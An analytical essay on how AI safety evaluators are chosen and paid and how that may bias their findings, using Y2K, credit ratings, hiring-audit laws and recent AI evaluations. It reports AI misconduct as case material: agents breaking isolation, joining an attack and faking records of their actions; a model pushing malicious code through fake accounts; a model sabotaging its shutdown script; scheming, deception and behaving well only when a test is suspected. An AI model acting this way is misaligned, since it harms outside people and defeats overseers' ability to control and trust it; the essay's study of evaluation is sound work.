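An AI evaluator could easily end up in the same argument. Suppose it warns that a model can help criminals break into companies, the developer adds a filter, and no such attack follows. To judge the warning fairly, people would need records started before the filter was added.

The first is a dated forecast that specifies what would count as a failure, where and by when it should occur, and how likely it is without precautions. Anderson's probabilities can be scored against what happened, but Gartner's can't be scored properly because nobody counted mission-critical failures afterwards. The evaluator should also record whether it sells the remedy.

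A forecast can also predict early signs of the danger. Gartner expected 35% of failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. When 1999 passed with no reported failures of critical systems, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. His argument was weaker for embedded chips, which forecasters expected to fail mostly at midnight on 31 December, but it gave governments a chance to reconsider before they had spent all the money.

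Investigators also need to know how often things go wrong in a normal year. If 2% of firms have a serious computer failure in an ordinary month, and 3% do after the feared date, the danger accounts for only the extra percentage point. Umpleby reports that customers had fewer problems than usual in January 2000.

A log of precautions should include unpublicized work by suppliers and other outsiders. With such a log, investigators could have found out whether Italy was really unprepared. Engineers should also record, as Anderson and his colleagues did, what would have happened if they had left each fault alone, because "needed fixing" could mean anything from a wrong date on a printout to a missile that wouldn't fire.

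Engineers can often test directly whether a repair was needed by keeping an unrepaired copy of the system. In 1997 the carmaker Chrysler set the clocks at one of its plants forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. An AI developer that adds a filter to a model could similarly keep a secure copy without it, and let an evaluator repeat the attacks that prompted the filter on both versions. Where a failure would do little harm and be easy to notice, an organisation could also leave a random sample of systems unrepaired. It would be wrong to do that with hospital equipment, or with a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe.

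Somebody outside the repair programme should collect reports of failures and have the money to investigate them. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the full extent of the problems would probably never be known, because companies and countries had no incentive to report them. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the bug and then, by Quiggin's account, published a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. Setting aside a thousandth of that sum in advance would have provided A$12 million for a proper evaluation.

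## What the record of AI evaluation shows so far

Nobody has yet tested whether AI evaluators reach different verdicts depending on who pays them, as Duflo and colleagues did for pollution auditors. The evidence so far is some studies of what evaluators disclose, one city's experience with audits of hiring software, and a few cases in which the public learned an unusual amount about how an evaluator worked. This evidence shows signs of both understated and overstated risk, and money is seldom the only possible explanation for either.

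### Short tests and missing contract terms

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them question a model and read its answers but not inspect its internal workings. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days.

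Poor access can hide flaws, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it can also cause false alarms, because evaluators who can't rerun or debug a test may overestimate what the model can do. Short tests therefore make verdicts less reliable in both directions, although evaluators probably miss dangers more often than they overstate them. Fees can't explain UK AISI's short testing window, since taxpayers fund the institute, but it depended on Anthropic for early access just as a paid evaluator would.

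Published reports rarely give the terms on which evaluators worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025 and scored their thoroughness from 0 to 2 on each of nine items. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for "integrity", which includes how the developer chose the evaluators and who paid them. Only three reports gave any details of selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to take the same tests as the model for comparison.

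All three came from developers. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored zero for integrity, although on average they were somewhat more thorough overall than the developers' reports (0.98 against 0.80). The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so an excellent evaluation could score badly. But they show why outsiders have found it so hard to look for bias, since a researcher couldn't have told from these reports which evaluations were paid and which were unpaid in order to compare them.

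### Employer-paid audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The employer or the tool's vendor normally pays. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, but in American discrimination cases a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign.

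For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits of 391 employers. The students found only 18, nearly all of which reported ratios above 0.8.

The tools may have been that fair, or the auditors may have been lenient. But the law also gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it covers their tools, so an employer that dislikes its audit may be able to decide that it never needed one and leave it unpublished. Suppose that 100 employers commission honest audits, and 30 of the audits find a ratio below 0.8. If 25% of the employers with higher ratios publish their audits, but only 5% of those with ratios below 0.8 do, about 92% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8, compared with 70% of all the audits.

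Some of the employers that published nothing may have been within the law because they didn't use a tool it covered. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who worked under the law. It found that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors, and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

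In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city department responsible for enforcement had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The review was a kind of backcheck on the regulator rather than on the auditors. The department took no fees from the employers, so its leniency had some other cause. It relied mostly on complaints, and job applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

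These studies are good evidence that employers control which audits the public sees. They can't show whether the auditors understated bias, because none of them repeated an auditor's calculations on an employer's own data.

### Bad news that developers let through

Some evaluators have published findings that reflect badly on developers. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic included this advice in the model's system card. Apollo was a small organisation that needed developers' cooperation, so its willingness to criticise the model is evidence against the strongest claims about how dependence on developers skews evaluations. But publishing the advice hurt Anthropic less than it might seem, because the company could say that it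 had largely fixed the problem in the version it released.

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported findings that were worse for OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report on the break-in at Hugging Face, describes how about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had successfully faked parts of the record of what they did.

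METR took no payment for this work but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the scope, which left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the starting date as 26 June, although nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later.

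OpenAI could also remove any information that wasn't public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. But the investigators could say whether the redactions mattered, and they wrote that, except where noted, none had removed anything important to their conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, which a company trying to bury the findings would be unlikely to do.

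In an unusually direct footnote to the report, METR writes that the investigators were "consciously aware" that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It says this worry about future access "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can't tell what the investigators would otherwise have written. The pressure existed even without a fee, and readers know about it only because METR disclosed it, which an evaluator that had softened its report much more could have chosen not to do.

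Evaluators can get better terms than these. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR about separate incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests. The agreement gives METR wide access for eight weeks and lets staff share confidential information.

Published criticism shows that developers sometimes allow unfavorable findings to be published, but it doesn't show how often they block them, because there is no public list of the evaluations that developers commission.

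### FrontierMath

Late disclosure of funding caused a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this.

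Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and Epoch's and OpenAI's tests used different amounts of computing power and different problem sets.

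OpenAI wanted a high score here because it was advertising its model's abilities. A safety evaluator would treat the same score as a warning, since a more capable model may also be more dangerous. The case supports Leicht's argument that developers sometimes benefit from high capability estimates, and it doesn't fit the idea that developer funding always makes AI look less powerful.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. It also keeps a holdout set of about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI can't see. If a model did much better on the other problems than on the holdout set, its developer may have trained it on those other problems. But the check is fairly weak. If a model's true success rate is 28%, its score on 50 problems will typically fall between about 16% and 40%, so a leak that raised the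 other scores by five points would be undetectable.

### The argument over scheming

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI, a government evaluator, made a well-known charge of overstatement against safety researchers in *Lessons from a Chimp*. The paper is about research on scheming, which means an AI system secretly pursuing aims its developers don't want. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers treated striking anecdotes as proof that the animals understood grammar. The paper argues that studies of scheming also rely too much on anecdotes, lack control conditions, and describe a model's behaviour in words such as "wants" and "pretends" that assume what the study should prove.

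In one such anecdote, from a 2023 test, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight to get a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA. People often retell the story without mentioning how much the human testers helped. Summerfield and colleagues blame researchers' prior beliefs more than money. Many of the papers come from an overlapping group of researchers who already expected AI to become dangerous and might therefore read ambiguous results as confirmation.

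A dispute from the same summer shows how a control condition can change a result. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script that would have shut it down before it finished its task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test but told the model that the shutdown took priority over the task, and the sabotage disappeared. Palisade then tested more models with more versions of the instructions and found that some still interfered with the shutdown after being told not to.

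The donor-funded group found a danger and the developer's employees found an innocent explanation, both consistent with their financial incentives. But each side could test the other's claim by changing a few sentences in the instructions, so progress was possible without anyone having to judge their motives.

Researchers who study scheming can also reply, correctly, that one well-documented case proves a behavior is possible. One case doesn't show how often the behavior occurs, but more recent work has started to measure this. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that o3 took covert actions in 13% of their tests, and in 0.4% after special training.

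Then, in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of UK AISI's tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) followed this up for the institute with 100 simulated scenarios and eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and two other models in none. The early anecdotes are still no better as evidence than they were, but these results make it hard to argue that researchers worried about such behaviour were imagining it. Summerfield's paper came from the same taxpayer-funded institute, so its funding evidently doesn't commit its staff to a single view of the danger.

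### Two accounts of one attack

The July incident comes closest so far to a case of differently funded assessors judging the same events. UK AISI had run a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's project and created fake accounts to press for the code to be approved.

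Both assessors had a stake in the findings. Anthropic had trained the model and the institute had designed the test, so each might have preferred to blame the other's work, but neither put all the blame there. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. The Record reports that the institute had already conceded in August that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree".

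They published their analyses on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares them:

| | UK AISI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of money | Taxpayers | Its own business |
| Most aggressive model tested | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 |
| Newer models | Far less of this behaviour | Far less of this behaviour |
| Why the newer models did better | Possibly because they recognised the test | Possibly because of better training |

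The one disagreement fits the difference in interests, since Anthropic benefits if people believe that its training has improved. Good evidence supports the institute's doubt, however. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 considered whether it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often, and a model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may not behave well elsewhere. Better training and awareness of the test could each explain part of the improvement, and Anthropic claimed only that training may have contributed.

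During the attack, Mythos 5 had described its target as a simulated person, so the institute also investigated whether it had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code and edited its notes to say, in up to 16 different ways, that the target was a real outsider. With about four edits, the model usually said when asked that an attack would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The finding reflects badly on the developer, whose cooperation the institute needs.

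The institute and Anthropic worked closely together, discussed their findings, and agreed on who could read the full transcripts. Their two accounts agree on the main facts, but this is weaker confirmation than if they had worked independently. METR is due to review the same transcripts.

Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, in September without first giving it to the institute, which it had never done before. Anthropic had also paused some other outside cybersecurity tests while it tightened its controls, so it may have had reasons other than displeasure. The institute included Mythos 5.1 in its October study, after the public release.

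Comparing the two organisations' figures for Mythos 5.1 would be misleading. The institute found that the model tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs, down from 60% for Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in its own simulations, down from roughly 80%. The two organisations probably used different scenarios and counted different things, which is a far likelier reason for the hundredfold gap than the developer judging its new model more harshly than the government does.

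### Comparisons that nobody has made

An AI version of the Gujarat experiment would give two groups of evaluators the same version of a model, with the same access, time and scoring rules, and randomly assign who chose and paid them. Backchecks would then show which group was closer to the truth.

The field of AI evaluation is too small for a simple comparison of two groups of evaluators. Researchers would need about 450 separate verdicts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the eight percentage points that Moore and colleagues found among auditors. The ICML study of system cards found only about 166 outside evaluations, and the evaluators used many different methods. Having both groups test the same models would reduce the number needed, but each developer would have to give two teams of evaluators access to its unreleased model and accept that it couldn't choose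 the teams.

Changes in payment over time could help show whether fees affect an evaluator's findings, as they did for credit ratings when Standard & Poor's began charging issuers. Researchers could compare an evaluator's reports from before and after it started taking fees, or its paid and unpaid work from the same year. They would need to know who paid for each report and on what terms, but evaluators have mostly left these details out of their reports. Developers would also need to keep old models available.

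A cheaper experiment could start now, because evaluators already have thousands of transcripts in which it is debatable whether a model's attack succeeded or a safeguard failed. Researchers could give the same transcripts to a few hundred testers, tell a random half that the developer had commissioned the work and the other half that an insurer had, and compare their scores. This would measure only how much the client's identity affects testers' judgement of the evidence in the transcripts. It would miss anything the developer had kept out of them by limiting the scope of the evaluation.

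## Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

A developer that hires its own evaluator chooses it, pays it, and decides what it may see and whether to rehire it. Donors, a pooled fund, insurers or a government could take over some of these decisions. Any of them could also make part of the fee depend on how accurate the evaluator proves to be.

### Donors

METR is the best-known evaluator funded mainly by donations. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative run from the conference organisation TED, as well as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR has accepted no money from AI companies, and it can't accept gifts made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It was previously open to gifts from employees who weren't senior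 decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half its funding.

An evaluator that gets no fee from a developer can criticise it without losing income. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion in a risk report, partly because a survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

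Donors can't give an evaluator access to unreleased models, however. In early 2026 METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies couldn't veto the public report, but each could drop out silently at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR offered this option because its work relies on good relationships with companies. For the same reason, METR objected to relatively few redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

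The developer may keep control of publication too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it removed nothing. The developer also still chooses which evaluators get access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its evaluators, and no donor could have added a fourth.

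METR also gets free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant". Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this is payment in kind, because model use is the main thing that developers sell. To avoid this gift, METR could in principle ask donors for money to buy the same use at the public price, but that wouldn't work for models that developers don't sell.

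### Where the donors' money comes from

A donor may also have an interest in the result. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and has called for developers to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, one of the funds that support METR.

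Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" stood between them and the evaluators. He then applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less.

Gyges traces one such chain of funding. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works there. Coefficient funded a programme at RAND, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects everybody understood where the money would end up, but concedes he can't prove it.

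Bak-Coleman expects the reply that some donors have moved their shares into charities and some former employees of AI companies have sold theirs. He answers that the structure matters more than any individual's actions, and that evaluators need both to be independent and to be seen as independent by the public.

Selling shares does more to reduce the conflict of interest than he allows, because a former employee who has sold everything no longer gains when the company does well. Giving the shares to a charity does less. The donor can't get richer from them, but the charity will have more to spend if the price rises, so its staff still have an interest in the company's success. The charity could remove that interest by selling the shares and investing in something else.

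The ties could also bias an evaluator in either direction. The oil comparison suggests that donors want the danger to look small, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report to get a job at the developer. But the Foundation for Freedom Online cited much the same network of donors and staff to argue that evaluators exaggerate the danger. Unlike an oil company's charity, many of these donors give because AI frightens them. A donor who fears AI and owns shares in Anthropic has reason to welcome alarming findings about AI in general and reassuring ones about Anthropic.

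A long funding chain also weakens the pressure on an evaluator. Suppose an evaluator gets 10% of its income from donors who hold shares in a developer, and a harsh report has a 5% chance of making them all stop giving. Its expected loss is 0.5% of its income. If the developer provided half the income and had a 30% chance of leaving, the expected loss would be 15%. These numbers are invented, but the difference is large enough that an evaluator with many donors should be considerably freer to publish harsh reports than one with two or three clients. The advantage shrinks if most donors know one another, hold the same shares and would react to a report in the same way.

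### A pooled fund

In July 2025, AI policy researchers Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies' capital spending then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so each would have owed roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is about what large American companies pay for their financial audits.

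An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, keep a list of approved methods, and replace a developer's evaluator after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and developers that retaliated would face sanctions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding.

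The sums look large enough for a start. A basic outside audit of a frontier developer might cost $300,000 to $600,000, so the smallest contribution, $10 million, would pay for 16 to 33 audits. Continuous checks with deep access could cost several million dollars a year for each developer, which the same contribution could also cover.

The fund would stop individual developers from shopping for an evaluator or rewarding a lenient one with another contract. If it picked one evaluator at random, the published risk in the earlier example would average 50, the true value, instead of 41.5. Because contributions depend on what developers spend, evaluators couldn't enlarge the fund by making AI look more dangerous.

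The developers as a group would still provide the money. If they had seats on the board, they could favour undemanding methods that suit them all, and the results could be too mild even if no evaluator was trying to please a particular company. A voluntary fund would also have to keep its members. If six companies contributed equally and one left over a harsh report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income and probably its access to that company's models.

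Evaluators would also have a new reason for caution. An evaluator that loses one developer's business can look for work with another, but if the fund were the only buyer, an evaluator that fell out with the fund's managers would have no other customers. The managers might dislike reports that upset members, or they might want dramatic findings that prove the fund is useful. Choosing at random among all qualified evaluators would give the managers less influence over each job, though they would still decide who qualified. The list of approved methods could also lead every evaluator to miss the same problems.

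The fund in Gujarat's pollution experiment worked alongside random assignment and repeat measurements, so its success is weak evidence for pooling money alone.

### Insurers

The model that inspired Koivula and Tlaie combined inspection with insurance. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure their boilers. It became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. Because the association insured the boilers it inspected, it had a good reason to find out whether they were likely to explode.

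An insurer that covered AI systems would also have a reason to dismiss an evaluator that errs in either direction. Suppose a policy pays $100 million if a model causes a severe incident within a year, and the true chance is 2%. The insurer would pay out $2 million a year on average, so if it adds a quarter for its costs and profit, the premium is $2.5 million. If its evaluator reports a chance of 1%, the insurer will charge $1.25 million and lose $750,000 a year on average. If the evaluator reports 4%, the insurer will charge $5 million, and a better-informed rival can take the customer for half that price.

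The second half of this argument depends on there being a rival insurer. If only one insurer offers cover and the customer believes the evaluator's report, the customer may pay $5 million for a policy with $2 million in expected claims. The insurer then profits from a high estimate. It might also welcome one if it also sells safety services, or if a regulator caps premiums at expected claims plus a fixed percentage, because a higher estimate would then allow a higher premium. A law requiring developers to buy insurance would strengthen these incentives where few firms sell it.

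Insurers can also have reasons to prefer low estimates. They collect premiums this year, but may not face a rare claim for ten years. A manager who earns a bonus for selling policies may therefore be happy with an evaluator who finds few problems. In the bond market, Fazeli found signs that insurers got generous ratings from an agency they paid, because the capital rules rewarded them for holding bonds that counted as safe.

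The insurer also has a financial interest in accuracy only up to the most it could have to pay. If the policy is capped at $100 million, an incident that does $200 million of damage costs the insurer the same as one that does $10 billion. The insurer has no financial reason to pay an evaluator to tell them apart, although the difference would matter a great deal to everyone else. It also has little reason to study harms for which no court would make the developer pay, which is why Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would need clear liability laws.

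They also point out that AI failures could be systemic and global, unlike car accidents. Suppose 200 companies use the same model, and each buys a $1 million policy against an event with a 1% chance of happening each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about two claims a year. If one flaw in the model would affect every customer at once, the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of paying $200 million. The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs far more capital in reserve and will charge extra for it. An outsider who estimated the risk from the premium would then overestimate it, even though nobody had exaggerated anything.

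Insurance is therefore most promising for failures that are fairly common, limited in size and clearly the developer's or user's responsibility, such as an agent deleting a client's files. The insurer would see enough claims to learn which evaluators were right. The public might learn less, because an insurer that had paid for a better estimate than its rivals' would lose its advantage by publishing it.

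### Assignment by a regulator

A government can make a developer accept an evaluator it didn't choose, even if the developer still pays. In May 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar system for credit ratings. Senator Al Franken's amendment would have created a board, made up mostly of investors' representatives, to choose the agency that gave each new structured security (such as the CDOs that did so badly in the financial crisis) its first rating. The issuer could have bought more ratings afterwards, but it couldn't have hidden the first one by going to another agency.

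The final Dodd-Frank Act required the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to study the idea and then introduce the Senate's system unless it found a better one. The SEC's staff published the study in December 2012 and recommended only a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC never adopted the system.

The large agencies opposed the plan, and some objections to it were serious. Investors might assume the government had approved an assigned rating and do less checking of their own. Agencies with a guaranteed share of the work might put less effort into it. The board could reward accuracy instead, but it would need years of data on defaults to learn which agencies were accurate. The SEC also had less drastic options, such as making issuers share their data with agencies they hadn't hired, so that those agencies could publish unsolicited ratings.

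The delay between the vote and the decision probably mattered too. The Senate voted while the crisis was fresh, but the SEC had to design a workable system two or three years later, when there was less public pressure. A law on AI evaluators could avoid this delay by specifying how to assign them.

If a regulator assigns evaluators, developers can't shop around for one or withhold repeat business. But the evaluator's next job then depends on the regulator, which may have preferences too. A regulator that fears blame for a missed danger could favour evaluators who raise many alarms, and one that has just approved a model might not want to hear that the approval was a mistake. Assigning evaluators at random helps with this problem, as it would with a pooled fund.

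A regulator with legal powers could also compel developers to provide access, which donors, funds and insurers can't do. Government evaluators without such powers depend on developers' goodwill, as other evaluators do. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute, and the American testing centre has relied on voluntary cooperation.

### Political pressure on the American testing centre

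Governments can also do the testing themselves, which replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

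ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former government officials who wouldn't give their names. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president.

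Neither report identifies a finding that anyone changed, but the centre's managers have little protection if somebody tries to change one. One director was hired and fired within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without those reports, outsiders can't compare the centre's results with anyone else's, which makes political influence hard to detect.

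The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Koivula and Tlaie would have asked a single developer to pay at least that much. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This could mean that developers want competent testing, or that they expect a government body to be less burdensome than a stricter law.

Political pressure can push a government evaluator towards either reassuring or frightening results. A government that has promised growth from AI has reason to prefer reassuring ones, and President Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But a government could also want frightening results to justify new powers, or to punish a developer whose leaders it dislikes. The government's preference can change at an election, while a developer's interest in a reassuring report about its own safeguards is much steadier.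 That makes a government evaluator's bias harder to predict and correct for, even if it is smaller on average.

Parliament or Congress could give the director of a testing body a fixed term, set the body's budget several years ahead and require it to publish its findings. The British institute has published unwelcome findings about developers' models, but it still depends on ministers for its budget.

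### Paying for accuracy

Whoever chooses the evaluator could make part of its pay depend on whether it was right. This is straightforward when someone can repeat the measurement, as with pollution in Gujarat. When the evaluator has given the probability of a future event, the payer needs a way to score it. The usual choice is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

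(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of a harm at 5% and another puts it at 60%.

| Forecast | Score if the harm occurs | Score if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 | (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 |
| 60% | (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The second evaluator scores much better if the harm occurs, and the first scores better if it doesn't. We can't tell from one result which forecast was more reasonable, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But an evaluator gets the best score on average by reporting what it believes. If it believes the chance is *q* and reports *p*, its expected score is worse by (*p* − *q*)² than if it had reported *q*, so it loses as much by overstating the risk as by understating it by the same amount.

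Small distortions also cost very little. Suppose an evaluator believes the chance is 5% and loses $100,000 times its Brier score. Reporting 60% would cost it an extra $30,250 on average, which is a real deterrent, but reporting 0% would cost it only $250. In the earlier example, an accurate report cost an evaluator an expected $1.2 million in lost business. For the penalty for reporting 0% to outweigh that loss, the payer would have to multiply the score by more than $480 million.

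A logarithmic score severely penalizes an evaluator for calling an event almost impossible shortly before it happens. But a small evaluator couldn't pay a huge penalty, and would know this when it made the forecast. Paying for accuracy therefore does little to protect estimates of rare harms as long as the developer can switch to another evaluator.

When harms are rare, the scores also take a long time to show which evaluator is more accurate. In the earlier example, 20 models that each had a 3% chance of causing a severe incident would more likely than not cause no incidents, and an evaluator who said 1% would then outscore one who correctly said 3%. The accurate evaluator would need more than 800 models to have about a 95% chance of having the better score. If six developers each released a model every two months, this would take more than 20 years, and the last models would have little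 in common with the first.

Forecasts of common events can be scored much sooner. For example, an evaluator could forecast whether outsiders will publish a working way around a model's safeguards within 30 days of its release. If this happens to 40% of models, an evaluator who says 40% would have about a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 20% after roughly 65 models, or less than two years at the same pace. A good record on such questions is some reason to trust an evaluator's judgement, but skill at predicting everyday failures may not extend to predicting a catastrophe.

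The payer also needs a question with a clear answer. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that developers don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. No one could give a Brier score to METR's judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its warning threshold, because "plausible" isn't a number and people could disagree about what counts as crossing.

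A warning can also worsen an evaluator's score if it leads the developer to prevent the harm. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of harm at 60% and the developer responds by adding an effective filter. The harm doesn't happen, so the evaluator scores 0.36, which is worse than the 0.0025 scored by a colleague who saw no problem and said 5%. The payer can avoid punishing useful warnings by asking for the chance of harm without the filter and testing that forecast on a secure copy of the unfiltered model.

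Evaluators might also influence the events they have forecast, for example by leaking a way to attack a safeguard they predicted would fail. The payer can prevent most of these leaks by withholding unpublished attacks on a model from anyone who has forecast that its safeguards will fail. If the payer rewards only the highest scorer, an evaluator that is slightly behind may do better by making an extreme forecast than by reporting what it believes. The payer can avoid this by giving each evaluator a bonus that depends only on its own score.

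## Independence rules for evaluators that developers still pay

The six companies that signed the White House accord are hiring their own auditors this month, under an agreement with no rules on independence. Most existing independence rules come from financial auditing, where Congress tightened them after Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The main voluntary text for AI evaluators is AEF-1, a standard and checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce's *Governance* page dates AEF-1 to 4 December 2025. The most detailed law is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. It doesn't cover AI models as such, but a legislator could copy most of it.

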